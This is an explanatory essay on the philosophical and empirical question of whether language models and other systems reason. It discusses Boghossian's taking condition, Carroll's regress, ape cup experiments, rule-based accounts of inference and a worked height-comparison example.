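# When a system counts as reasoning: the proposed criteria, the problem of drawing a line, and what internal structure can show

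## What is being asked when we ask whether a system reasons

Reasoning, in the ordinary sense, is getting from things one already accepts to a conclusion that follows from them, often through intermediate steps. People do it when they prove a theorem or work out which trains to take. People have long asked whether animals reason too, and more recently whether machines do. Much of the recent argument has been about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

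That argument is now in an odd state. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported, and yet it remains a matter of dispute whether such models reason at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a joke of the clash in a title: Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. ("Stochastic parrot" is a dismissive name from 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability.)

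The two camps mostly agree about results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published some months before the Riemann proof, quotes both on an earlier success, an OpenAI model's solution of a famous problem about distances between points. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said "We are in wondrous times", but he also holds that such models do "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said of the same solution that the model "is reasoning like a human would". Since both accept the proof, a harder one probably won't end their disagreement.

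### Criterion, threshold and evidence

Part of the trouble is that "does it reason?" combines three questions. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, complains that the grounds of the disagreement are often unclear. Separating the questions makes them somewhat clearer.

A criterion for reasoning distinguishes it from other processes. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human abilities, defines reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or drawing inferences, which typically excludes automatic pattern matching. "Drawing inferences" is nearly a synonym for reasoning, so the definition separates reasoning from other processes mainly by excluding pattern matching.

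A threshold is how much of a criterion a system must meet to count as reasoning. Suppose the criterion is joining premises together. One program can join two premises but not three, and another can join fifty, but only when they are about height. Deciding whether either program reasons requires a threshold as well as a criterion. Researchers can often do without a threshold. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes retrieving knowledge from reasoning by how much a system must transform information to reach its answer, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. This is enough to compare tasks, but it leaves open where retrieval stops.

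Evidence is whatever would show that a system meets the criterion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that we still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Correct answers are the usual evidence, but *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are weak evidence, because a system can also reach a correct answer by recalling it or following a familiar association.

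A well-known result shows what happens when the three get mixed up. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested models on puzzles that could be made more complex while their logic stayed the same. Beyond a certain complexity, the models' accuracy collapsed. The collapse is evidence about how far the models get. To conclude from it that they were never reasoning, even on the puzzles they solved, we would also need a criterion (say, that a reasoner applies an explicit algorithm) and a threshold. A person without pen and paper also loses track of a long enough puzzle, and we don't conclude that she wasn't reasoning about the short ones.

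Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple team's result came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. His reply changes the evidence but, like the result itself, does not settle what counts as reasoning, since a model might solve longer puzzles with a better algorithm or with a larger stock of remembered patterns. The Apple team did make one claim that bears directly on the criterion, which is that the models failed to use explicit algorithms. But that claim is about how the models work, and accuracy alone cannot establish it.

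### How a language model produces an answer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce a whole text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and human ratings so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text.

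Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer updates these lists through a step called attention, which mixes in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". By the last layer, the numbers at each position reflect much of the surrounding text, and the network computes its prediction from them.

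A forward pass is one run of a model from input to output. The number of layers is fixed, so every pass has the same number of successive stages, however hard the question is. Models get around this limit by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Each new token goes back in as input, so later passes can build on the results of earlier ones. Millière and Buckner note that this allows models to solve step-by-step problems that no single forward pass could. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained many models to write such text routinely and sold them as "reasoning models".

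Neither a system's name nor the text it produces shows whether it reasons. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a chain of thought does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. In 2024, researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, which suggests that some of the benefit can come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words.

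The word "inference" also causes confusion. In machine learning it often means running a trained model to get a prediction, and in that sense every language model performs inference whenever someone uses it. In the debate about reasoning, it means drawing a conclusion from premises. People disagree about whether running a model ever amounts to doing that.

It also helps to distinguish what a system computes, meaning which output it gives for each input, from the procedure it uses to get there. If one child knows 7 × 8 by heart and another adds up seven eights, both say 56. Someone who sees only their answers can't tell which child worked it out this time.

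### The height task

People, too, solve problems of the same form by different procedures. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, point out that you know almost without thinking that windmills are larger than toasters, though you have probably never compared them. But if you hear that Max is taller than Owen, Leo is taller than Max, and Owen is taller than Zoe, you may have to work out step by step how Leo compares with Zoe. Psychologists call both cases transitive inference and have studied it in pigeons, rats, monkeys and people.

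The height task is a slightly larger version of the Leo problem. There are seven people: Ann, Bea, Cal, Dee, Eve, Fay and Gus. Six statements of the form "Ann is taller than Bea", in any order, compare each person with the next one down in height. The system must then say which of two people is taller. The statements directly compare six of the 21 possible pairs, and the system must combine statements to answer for the other 15. If heights run from Ann down to Gus, answering "Bea or Eve?" takes three statements: Bea is taller than Cal, Cal than Dee, and Dee than Eve.

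Four quite different systems may get this right.

A *lookup table* stores an answer for every possible input. For these seven names it needs about 152 million entries (5,040 possible orders of height × 720 possible orders of the statements × 42 ways of naming two people in the question). The table finds the entry that matches the input and returns its answer, without ever combining two statements.

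The *score learner* keeps one score per person and names whoever has the higher score. It learns only from neighbouring pairs, always with the same order of heights. When it gets a pair wrong, it raises the taller person's score and lowers the shorter person's. Once it gets all six neighbouring pairs right, the scores are in order from Ann down to Gus. Because numerical order is transitive, it then also gets the 15 pairs it never practised right. But the scores fit only that order of heights. If six new statements reverse the order, the learner still compares the old scores and gets every question wrong.

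The *chain program* works from the statements it has just received. Asked about Bea and Eve, it looks for the statement that Bea is taller than someone, finds Cal, does the same for Cal, and continues until it reaches Eve. If it had started from Eve, it would have gone through Fay to Gus without reaching Bea. Because the six statements form a single line, that would also mean Bea is taller. The procedure is the same for any names and any order of heights, but it takes more steps when the two people are further apart in that order.

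The last system is a *trained transformer* whose method nobody knows. It was trained on many height problems with their answers, and it now answers well. Its weights might encode stored scores, something like the chain program, a partial lookup table, or some mixture of these.

This uncertainty arises in practice, because success on such a task is weak evidence of which method a transformer learned. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on almost the same task, with seven images in place of people and questions about neighbouring pairs only. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the network arranged the items along a line, much as the score learner does, and extended the ranking to pairs it had never seen. When every problem had a fresh order, the network learned to find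 the matching pair among the statements and copy its answer. This gave excellent results on neighbours, but on other pairs the network did better than chance only when one item was at the very top or bottom of the order, because such an item is always on the same side of its comparison. Networks that also practised on distant pairs did learn to handle fresh orders. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, likewise found that small transformers trained only on neighbouring comparisons placed the items along a line in their correct order.

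Testing can narrow the possibilities. As long as the heights keep their familiar order, all four systems may give identical answers. When the order changes, the score learner gives wrong answers, but the lookup table and the chain program still answer everything correctly. Telling those two apart requires measuring something other than correctness, such as how long each answer takes.

Russin and colleagues used distance to distinguish two methods of judging order. If a system compares stored scores that are slightly noisy, items far apart in the order should be easier to tell apart. If it follows a chain of relations, a longer distance means more steps and more chances for error. In an experiment with 40 people, accuracy rose with distance for an order they had learned beforehand. For new items whose relations were on display, accuracy fell and answers took longer as distance grew. Of 18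 large language models, 15 showed the same reversal in accuracy between familiar facts, such as the populations of countries, and newly invented people ranked by height. This is good but indirect evidence that one system can use both methods. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, try to observe the method itself.

Even a complete description of all four systems would not say which of them reason. That depends on the criterion, and the main views in the debate pick different ones:

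- Reasoning needs a thinker who takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that, as the philosopher Paul Boghossian holds.
- Reasoning is a process that applies rules to structured representations, in the same way whatever the premises happen to be about.
- Reasoning is a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on the problem, which is the definition that Nwadike and colleagues defend.
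- Predicting text is not reasoning, because, as Højer argues, a language model reproduces statistical regularities of its training text and nothing in its design or training enforces logic.
- Performance is enough: a system that reliably solves the problems that call for reasoning is reasoning, a position close to the title of Kempt and Lavie (2026), *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*

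## The view that reasoning needs a thinker who sees the premises as support

Paul Boghossian's criterion is about the thinker more than the procedure. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from an ordinary case. You wake up, recall that it rained last night, combine this with your knowledge that rain makes the streets wet, and conclude that the streets are wet. In his view this step is an inference only if it meets what he calls the taking condition: you take your premises to support your conclusion, and you draw the conclusion because of that. (The article came out in print in 2014, which is the year later writers usually give for the condition.)

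An inference in this sense is an event in someone's thinking, unlike an argument, which is a set of statements that can exist without anyone thinking about it. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and must believe the conclusion because of that. A juror who sees that the fingerprints point to the butler, but believes him guilty only because she dislikes him, hasn't inferred his guilt from the evidence.

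### Caused by a premise or drawn from it

Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, immediately thinks how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. Your belief about the wet streets also has a cause, but you inferred it from what you remembered.

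According to Boghossian, two simpler accounts of this difference fail. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts a transition between mental representations as reasoning if it happens on the basis of their content, but the depressive's thoughts also meet that condition. Adding that the premise must really support the conclusion would exclude bad reasoning, which is common and is still reasoning. The depressive seems not to be reasoning because he doesn't *take* the one thought to support the other.

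The main argument for the condition is that we hold people responsible for their reasoning. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, points out that a person's digestion can be good or bad, but we don't blame her for it because she doesn't control it. We do criticise people for jumping to conclusions, and we count it against their rationality. This makes sense if drawing a conclusion is something a person does. If one thought merely follows another, reasoning happens to her much as digestion does. Taking the premises to support the conclusion would explain the difference, since she then draws the conclusion because she approves of the step. Boghossian says he can't see what else would explain it, though he doesn't claim that nothing else could.

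The philosopher Mark Richard thinks reasoning doesn't require the thinker to see the premises as support. He compares the thinker to a vice-president for quality control, who is responsible for the widgets without assembling any. In the same way, I might be responsible for conclusions that an automatic process delivers, because I can check them and reject them. Boghossian replies that this makes me responsible for keeping the belief, not for the reasoning that led to it, and that checking the belief would itself require reasoning.

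He also argues that the condition would explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. Without the long proof, no ordinary person can see that the axioms support the theorem. The condition would also explain why it is so odd to say "My horoscope promises great things, so I'll pass the test, but horoscopes are no evidence about tests." McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reply that limits on how irrational a person can be are enough to explain both cases. It is just as odd to believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. Yet a belief can't require a further belief that there is a reason for it, or having one belief would require having infinitely many. This reply seems right, and it leaves responsibility as the best ground for the condition.

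### Carroll's regress

The best-known difficulty for the condition is more than a century older than the condition. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagined a conversation about a small piece of geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

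The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that if they are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept the conditional, and the Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes it down as C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. But the Tortoise now has to accept Z only if it follows from A, B and C, and he hasn't granted that yet. So Achilles writes down D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he needs E, which says the same about A, B, C and D. When the narrator comes back some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

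The same regress arises for the taking condition if taking is a belief that works as a premise. Suppose you believe that it rained and that rain makes the streets wet. To infer that the streets are wet, you must also believe that these two premises support that conclusion. If this third belief joins the premises, you now need to believe that all three support the conclusion. That belief becomes a fourth premise, and so on without end. Since people do infer things, taking must work in some other way.

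Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the regress returns whatever the content of the taking. If the thinker takes it that whenever premises of this form are true, so is the conclusion, they must recognise the present case as an instance and apply the general claim to it, which is another inference. If the taking concerns only this one step, the thinker must work it out from something more general, since people can make any number of new inferences of a familiar kind, and working it out is also an inference. Making the process unconscious doesn't help, because unconscious processes can't finish an infinite series either.

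### Ways out

Boghossian once thought these problems couldn't be solved, but by 2018 he had an answer to both. He argued that the basic takings rest on intuitions, not inferences. It simply strikes us that if premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be too. A taking can then guide us to the conclusion without a further inference. For example, a tennis player may intend to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. When the ball arrives, this general intention controls her stroke without her inferring anything from it.

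Others have looked for a different kind of state. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, reports two such attempts. Christopher Peacocke proposes an attitude unlike any other, and Matthew Boyle proposes a state that is less than an explicit belief but more than a blind mechanism. Melis also reports Eric Marcus's objection that the regress doesn't depend on calling the state a belief. If an inference is in good standing only if the thinker in some way accepts that the premises support the conclusion, we can ask what puts that acceptance in good standing.

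Marcus's objection depends on the assumption that whatever backs an inference needs the same sort of backing. A defender of intuitions can deny this. When I see a friend across the street, my experience justifies my belief that he is there without my first judging that the experience supports the belief, and an intuition might work the same way. McHugh and Way allow that intuitions may have this advantage over beliefs.

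The tennis player is more of a problem, because of a point Wright makes. If a state can guide what we do, in line with its content, without any further inference or taking, then some rational transitions don't meet the taking condition. And if we have to allow such transitions somewhere, we need a reason not to count the step from the rain to the wet streets as one of them. This objection is harder to answer than Marcus's, since Wright grants that the regress stops and asks why it couldn't have stopped one step earlier.

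Wright would therefore drop the condition. He suggests instead that a thinker infers a conclusion when she accepts it *for the reason* that she accepts the premises. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge heads for the kitchen. The desire and the belief are her reasons, and she doesn't also need to think that they are good ones. On this proposal the depressive still isn't inferring, because having fun is not his reason for believing that people suffer. But Wright admits that he has no account of what it is to act for a reason. He also can't yet explain why a habitual fallacy counts as an inference.

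McHugh and Way also reject the condition, but they keep something weaker. In their view, someone who infers *treats* her premises as supporting her conclusion, and commits herself to the premises supporting it. She needn't have any thought about support, much as a person who sits down treats the chair as solid without thinking about it.

### Children, apes and two cups

A second objection to the condition is that it demands too much. In an example of Boghossian's, a young boy called Jack is searching for his friend Jill in a game of hide and seek. He notices her bicycle by a tree, thinks that she wouldn't have left it where she was hiding, and looks elsewhere. To meet the condition, he would seem to need the concept of one thing supporting another, which young children may not have. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge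 we ordinarily think we get by inference. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject such accounts because they exclude unconscious reasoning and reasoning in animals. Buckner has proposed a minimum standard for inference that animals without language can meet.

Boghossian replies that taking is often tacit. When you first get a phone, you consciously follow the rules for unlocking it. Later you do it with your mind on other things, but the rules still guide you, and you recall them when something goes wrong. He also conjectures that children acquire a rough concept of "follows from" at around three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality. He is willing to exclude animals, since he doubts that they control their thinking in the way responsibility requires.

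Whether animals infer is partly an empirical question. In a well-known test, the psychologist Josep Call gave 30 apes (12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos) a choice between two cups, one of which held food (*Inferences About the Location of Food in the Great Apes*, 2004). In some trials the apes could look inside a cup. In others the experimenter shook one, which rattled if it held food. In the important trials, the experimenter showed or shook only the empty cup, so the ape saw no food or heard no rattle. An ape that then picks the other cup has neither seen nor heard the food.

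As a group, the apes picked the cup with the food. Control tests counted against the simpler explanations that they were just drawn to noisy cups, were put off by silent ones, or had learned during the study to use the sound as a cue. Call concluded that the apes understood that the food caused the noise. However, only nine of the 30 individuals beat chance in both the visual and auditory conditions.

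The choice fits a valid form of argument called disjunctive syllogism: the food is in A or B, it isn't in A, so it is in B. But an ape might choose correctly without deducing anything. *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* describes two ways this could happen. The animal might avoid the cup it knows to be empty and take the other because it is the only one left. Or it might treat "maybe A" and "maybe B" as separate guesses, without grasping that if one is wrong the other must be right. It would then drop the first guess and act on the second.

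To test this, Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2023) gave chimpanzees a two-cup task and then a harder one with three cups, in a study Melis discusses. With two cups, 14 of 16 chimpanzees did well above chance, and the group chose correctly in 95% of trials. In the three-cup task, the researchers hid one piece of apple behind a screen that covered only cup A, and another behind a screen that covered cups B and C. Cup A therefore certainly held food, while B and C each had an even chance of holding it. The chimpanzees chose A in only 51% of trials, close to the 50% the researchers had set as chance. The researchers took this result as a reason to doubt that chimpanzees solve even the two-cup task by logic.

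Melis thinks this conclusion is hasty, because the three-cup task requires comparing probabilities and the two-cup task does not. He notes that people who fail a university logic quiz can still make simple deductions. He also questions the baseline, since a random choice among three cups would select A only a third of the time, which would make 51% look like partial success. A later experiment supports part of his case. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* reports that chimpanzees handled both variants of disjunctive syllogism when they faced the options one after another. Complicated procedures may therefore explain some of the earlier failures, though probably not all, because human infants still fail a simplified four-cup version.

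The outcome of this dispute won't show whether apes meet the taking condition. An ape might deduce where the food is without thinking about whether its evidence supports that conclusion, and a person who makes a shaky guess may well take her evidence to support it. The experiments show that apes respond to evidence about one cup when they choose the other, but a defender of the condition can accept this and still ask whether the ape sees the empty cup as a reason.

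### Taking without reflection

Melis thinks apes are capable of a kind of taking premises to support a conclusion. He first describes it in terms of a reasoner's dispositions, using work by Ralph Wedgwood and Errol Lord on rational dispositions. Suppose Sam, who can't stand Real Madrid, hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so the premise does support the conclusion, but Sam would have concluded the same from almost anything. A real reasoner would not base a conclusion on premises that gave it no reasonable support, though she could still make honest mistakes about what supports it. She would also give up the conclusion if she stopped accepting a premise, unless she had other grounds for it.

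This doesn't yet explain what taking is like for the subject, so Melis turns to epistemic feelings, such as the sense of being right or unsure. In one kind of experiment, subjects learn to sort images into dense and sparse patterns, with a time-out for each mistake. They are then allowed to skip trials without penalty. Both people and other animals tend to skip the borderline images. A feeling of uncertainty would explain this, even in an animal that can't think about its own knowledge. Nicholas Shea has suggested that such feelings can also attach to the step from premises to a conclusion. The subject draws the conclusion when the feeling of rightness is strong and hesitates when it is weak.

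Appealing to a feeling avoids Carroll's version of the regress, because that version needs a statement that Achilles can write in his notebook, and a feeling isn't a statement. Marcus's version is harder to escape. Melis traces the regress to a demand for some reassurance that the premises support the conclusion. If the feeling is meant to provide it, we can ask why the subject should trust the feeling. Melis accepts that such feelings are fallible, and he cites experiments by Valerie Thompson and colleagues in which the feelings followed the plausibility of a conclusion more closely than the validity of the argument.

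He could give a better answer, that the dispositions make the step rational and the feeling only helps to guide it, which avoids starting a regress. But this kind of taking is close to what McHugh and Way call treating the premises as support, which they accept while rejecting the taking condition. Boghossian used taking to explain the difference between deductive and inductive inference, but the feeling is the same for both, except perhaps in strength.

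### Where the line falls

Boghossian numbers the kinds of human inference by how explicit they are. At 2.0 a person asks herself what follows from her beliefs, sees that something does and knows why. At 1.75 she sees that it follows but can't say why. The rain case, quick and nearly automatic, is 1.5, and Jack's thought about the bicycle is 1.25. Boghossian counts all of these as inference, but not the transitions in animals, in the unconscious workings of the visual system or in machines. He draws a "bright line" between the transitions for which we can hold a thinker responsible and the rest.

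He thinks that a taking state is present at every level, openly or tacitly, so the numbers are not degrees of taking. Still, the line seems less sharp near the lowest level. A child presumably comes to grasp "follows from" gradually, and we blame a four-year-old less than an adult for jumping to a conclusion. If responsibility comes in degrees, it is unclear why the taking that is supposed to explain it should not. On Melis's account, taking does come in degrees, because a feeling can be stronger or weaker and a subject can be sensitive to more or less of the evidence.

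In the height task, a person who works out that Bea is taller than Eve takes the statements about Bea, Cal, Dee and Eve to support her answer. On Boghossian's view, the lookup table, the score learner and the chain program all fail to reason. The chain program comes closest, since it uses the right statements in the right order, but it does not take them to support its answer. The trained transformer would also fail if it turned out to use the same method.

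Melis's external test sorts the systems differently. The score learner fails because it ignores new statements. The chain program and the lookup table both seem to pass, even though the table only looks up its answers. The test therefore can't pick out reasoners without the second half of his account, feelings of rightness, and there is no reason to think either system has them.

Boghossian excludes machines in a single sentence, on the grounds that we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. This describes our present practice. To show that the practice could never rightly change, he would need to explain what it is to control one's own thinking, and he concedes that philosophers understand this poorly.

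Before a system can take premises as support, it must have some. Boghossian defines inference as a move between beliefs or suppositions, so a system that accepts nothing has no premises. If language models lack beliefs and similar attitudes, they can't reason in this sense, as Millière and Buckner point out, and producing a correct proof would not change that. Replacing the taking condition with Wright's proposal wouldn't help, because there too the reasons are things that the thinker accepts.

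Millière and Buckner describe a range of philosophical positions on whether models have beliefs. Sceptics think that talk of a model's beliefs is a confusion that comes from treating machines like people. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) find good evidence that models have internal representations but leave open whether these are beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the question. Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models do answer questions, and that answering a question involves beliefs and intentions. Researchers also disagree about proposed tests for belief-like states.

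Even a model with beliefs might move from one to another as the depressive does. To reason, on this view, it would also have to take some of its beliefs to support others. The word "therefore" in its chain of thought is weak evidence that it does. Boghossian treats people's use of "so" and "therefore" as a sign that they take their premises to support their conclusions, but McHugh and Way reply that "so" may only mark that the speaker is making an inference. A model trained on human arguments would produce such words whether or not it took its premises to support its conclusions.

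## The view that reasoning is a rule-governed process over structured representations

Someone who gives up the taking condition still has to explain why the depressive isn't inferring one thought from the other. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists look for the difference in how one internal state leads to the next, whether or not the thinker is aware of the step or approves of it. A criterion of this kind could cover unconscious reasoning, and perhaps animals and machines too. But everything that happens in a mind or a computer consists of states causing other states, so its defenders must say which of these transitions are inferences. Millière and Buckner compare three accounts, which differ mainly in how much they require.

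### Logic built into the mind

The strictest account comes from the philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2018). They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A transition from state A to state B is one if it meets three conditions:

- A and B are "discursive", meaning that they have parts put together in the way that words make up a sentence.
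- The system has a built-in rule of the form "if a state like this, then a state like that", and A and B fit the rule because of how their parts are arranged. The rule may depend on logical words such as "if" and "not", but not on what else the states are about.
- No other factor is responsible for the move from A to B.

The first condition separates sentences from pictures. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into words and phrases, and cutting it anywhere else ("Bana", "nas a") gives nonsense. You can cut a picture of a banana anywhere, and each piece still shows part of the scene, so a picture has no fixed parts for a logical rule to work on.

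Modus ponens is the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Boghossian's inference from the rain to the wet streets has this form. A thinker whose mind has the rule built in will make the same kind of inference about bananas or taxes. A system might instead have a fixed routine that goes straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". That routine is also a rule, but not a logical one, since it works only for rain and streets.

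Suppose you eat a banana every morning and spend your evenings looking forward to it. In time, the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" may bring on the thought "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" by habit alone. The thoughts are sensibly related, but the link between them is an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish associations from inferences by what would change them. If you learned that bananas were really red and that you had been tricked, you would stop inferring yellow from banana. The association would remain, and only repeated experience of one thing without the other would weaken it. By this test, the depressive isn't inferring if his gloomy thought would keep turning up just as before despite good arguments against it.

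A thinker can follow a rule without believing it, as long as her mind is built so that thoughts of one form produce thoughts of another unless something interferes. This avoids Carroll's regress, because the rule never becomes a further premise. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum even argue that a built-in rule amounts to an implicit kind of taking, since the thinker draws the conclusion because she has the rule.

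An experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012) provides some evidence that the mind contains logical rules. People read a sentence of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds. P then flashed up for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to be aware of it. This made Q easier to process, but flashing Q didn't make P easier to process. An association between P and Q should work in both directions, so the result suggests that something like modus ponens was operating without awareness. It doesn't show that the mind contains many other rules of this kind.

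It also does not show that thoughts in general are built like sentences, which the account requires and some researchers deny. On this account, an ape that finds one cup empty and picks the other is making an inference if it has both premises as sentence-like thoughts and a built-in rule for "or". If apes have no sentence-like thoughts, none of their choices between cups are inferences, even when they pass sophisticated tests.

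### The same procedure whatever the subject

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a more general distinction between two kinds of computation, based on why their steps are reliable. A step is reliable if true inputs guarantee a true output or at least make one likely. It is content-specific if it is reliable only because of the particular things its input and output represent. For example, a network that labels photographs may go from a certain pattern of shapes to "train". This step is usually right, but only because those shapes tend to be trains, and it doesn't help the network label a picture of a cherry.

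A content-independent step applies the same procedure whatever its inputs are about, and the reason the procedure is right doesn't depend on what they are about either. Shea's example is the argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and so Socrates is mortal. Anyone who can follow this argument can also conclude that Oleg is skittish when told that all meerkats are skittish and that Oleg is a meerkat.

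Modus ponens is content-independent in this sense, whereas a learned association is content-specific, even when it connects two complete thoughts. Someone may go directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" because she has learned to associate the two thoughts. If she instead uses the premise that dogs bark to reach the conclusion, her last step is content-independent.

Shea's distinction gives the same results as the stricter account in the cases so far, but the two differ in others because a content-independent step needn't follow a rule of logic or involve anything like a sentence. Shea discusses game-playing systems that store a record of each situation they meet and the reward that followed. When such a system meets a new situation, it compares that situation with each stored one and averages the rewards, giving the closest matches more weight. The calculation is the same for every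 record, though a record may be just a list of numbers.

### Similarity in place of logic

Buckner's minimum standard requires neither sentence-like thoughts nor logical rules, because it has to admit animals without language. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can make a practical inference by judging similarity, using rich representations such as mental maps or models. Rules of thumb that suit its environment guide the judgement. Merely triggering a memorised response is not enough. A language model would meet the standard only if its internal transitions were guided by procedures that generalise and are sensitive to structure.

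The slides *Natural Assessments in Animal Cognition* give an example of judging by similarity. A cat is considering a jump it has never made before. It compares the jump with what was typical of its past successful jumps, including how they looked and which movements they took. If the match is close enough, the cat jumps. Given two possible jumps, it picks the closer match.

A cat that judges a jump by comparing it with past ones would meet Buckner's standard. The process might well be content-independent too, if the cat compares every jump with past ones in the same way, but it would be a bare inferential transition only if the cat's representations were sentence-like. Someone who uses modus ponens meets all three standards, while a cat that had simply learned to leap at the sight of one particular shelf would meet none of them.

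One objection is that similarity judgements may themselves come from associative learning. The slides end with the question of what we would say about a mechanism that was built out of "mere association" and worked only in one domain, but gave the same results as formal procedures. Buckner answers that such judgements can be rational if the features they compare fit the way the environment works. A cat that compares the width of gaps is then better placed than one that compares the colour of shelves. Laukaityte and Colombo (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, deny that there is a sharp division. They think transitions range from the merely causal to the conscious and linguistic, with many cases in between. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, similarly propose comparing inferences along several dimensions.

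### The height task again

The three standards give different verdicts on the systems in the height task:

| System | Bare inferential transition | Content-independent computation | Buckner's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No |
| Score learner | No | Only when it compares scores | Probably |
| Chain program | Not as it stands | Yes, for any names | Yes |
| Trained transformer | Depends on its method | Depends on its method | Depends on its method |

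The lookup table gives the right answer only because that answer was already stored for that exact input. Its search may look content-independent because it works the same way for every input.

The score learner contains nothing like a sentence, so it makes no bare inferential transitions. Its scores do form a simple map of the heights, and comparing places on this map is much like what Buckner allows. *How to reason without words* (2009), which also treats inference as categorisation, notes that people and animals perform similarly on some tasks of this type. The learner fails when the order of heights is reversed, but a good rule of thumb can also fail in unfamiliar surroundings. A more serious limitation is that the learner does not use the six statements, so if it infers anything, it does so from its stored scores.

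The score learner's method mixes the two kinds of process that Shea distinguishes. It compares two numbers by the same procedure whoever they belong to, but it can go from the name "Bea" to Bea's score only because training gave Bea that score.

The chain program looks like the best example of reasoning among the four. Its procedure works for any names, but not for every relation. Chaining is valid for "is taller than" but not for "has beaten at tennis", since Ann may have beaten Bea, and Bea beaten Cal, without Ann having beaten Cal. Shea's discussion includes procedures that handle a single relation, such as "is a parent of", regardless of which people it relates, so the chain program seems content-independent enough for him.

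Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require more, because they think a logical rule must ignore which relations are involved as well as which people. In their view, the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" is an inference only if the thinker also represents that red things are coloured and uses that to reach the conclusion. Otherwise it is an association. By the same standard, the chain program would need a stored premise that if one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first is taller than the third. It would then have to apply general rules of logic to this premise. It has no such premise, because the programmer wrote the fact about height into the procedure.

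A programmer could easily rewrite the program to hold the fact as a premise, and its answers would stay the same. The new version could drop the premise if given information that it was false, while the original would need new code. This difference seems too small to settle whether a system that combines three statements to compare Bea with Eve is reasoning about their heights.

Some of the transformers that Geerts and colleagues trained copied the answer from the matching statement. This procedure works for any items, so it is content-independent, but it never joins two premises. Content-independence therefore can't be enough for reasoning. If it were, looking up a name in a list would count as reasoning.

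### Calculators and theorem provers

Few people would say that a pocket calculator reasons, even though it adds any two numbers by the same procedure. It performs only regular logical and mathematical operations, which Shea counts as content-independent in classical computers.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could exclude calculators on the grounds that the rules of addition aren't rules of logic, but that wouldn't exclude a simple theorem prover. A few lines of code can search a list of formulas and add "Q" whenever the list contains both "P" and "if P then Q". The formulas have parts, as sentences do, and the program has modus ponens built in. If nothing interferes, the program appears to meet all three conditions.

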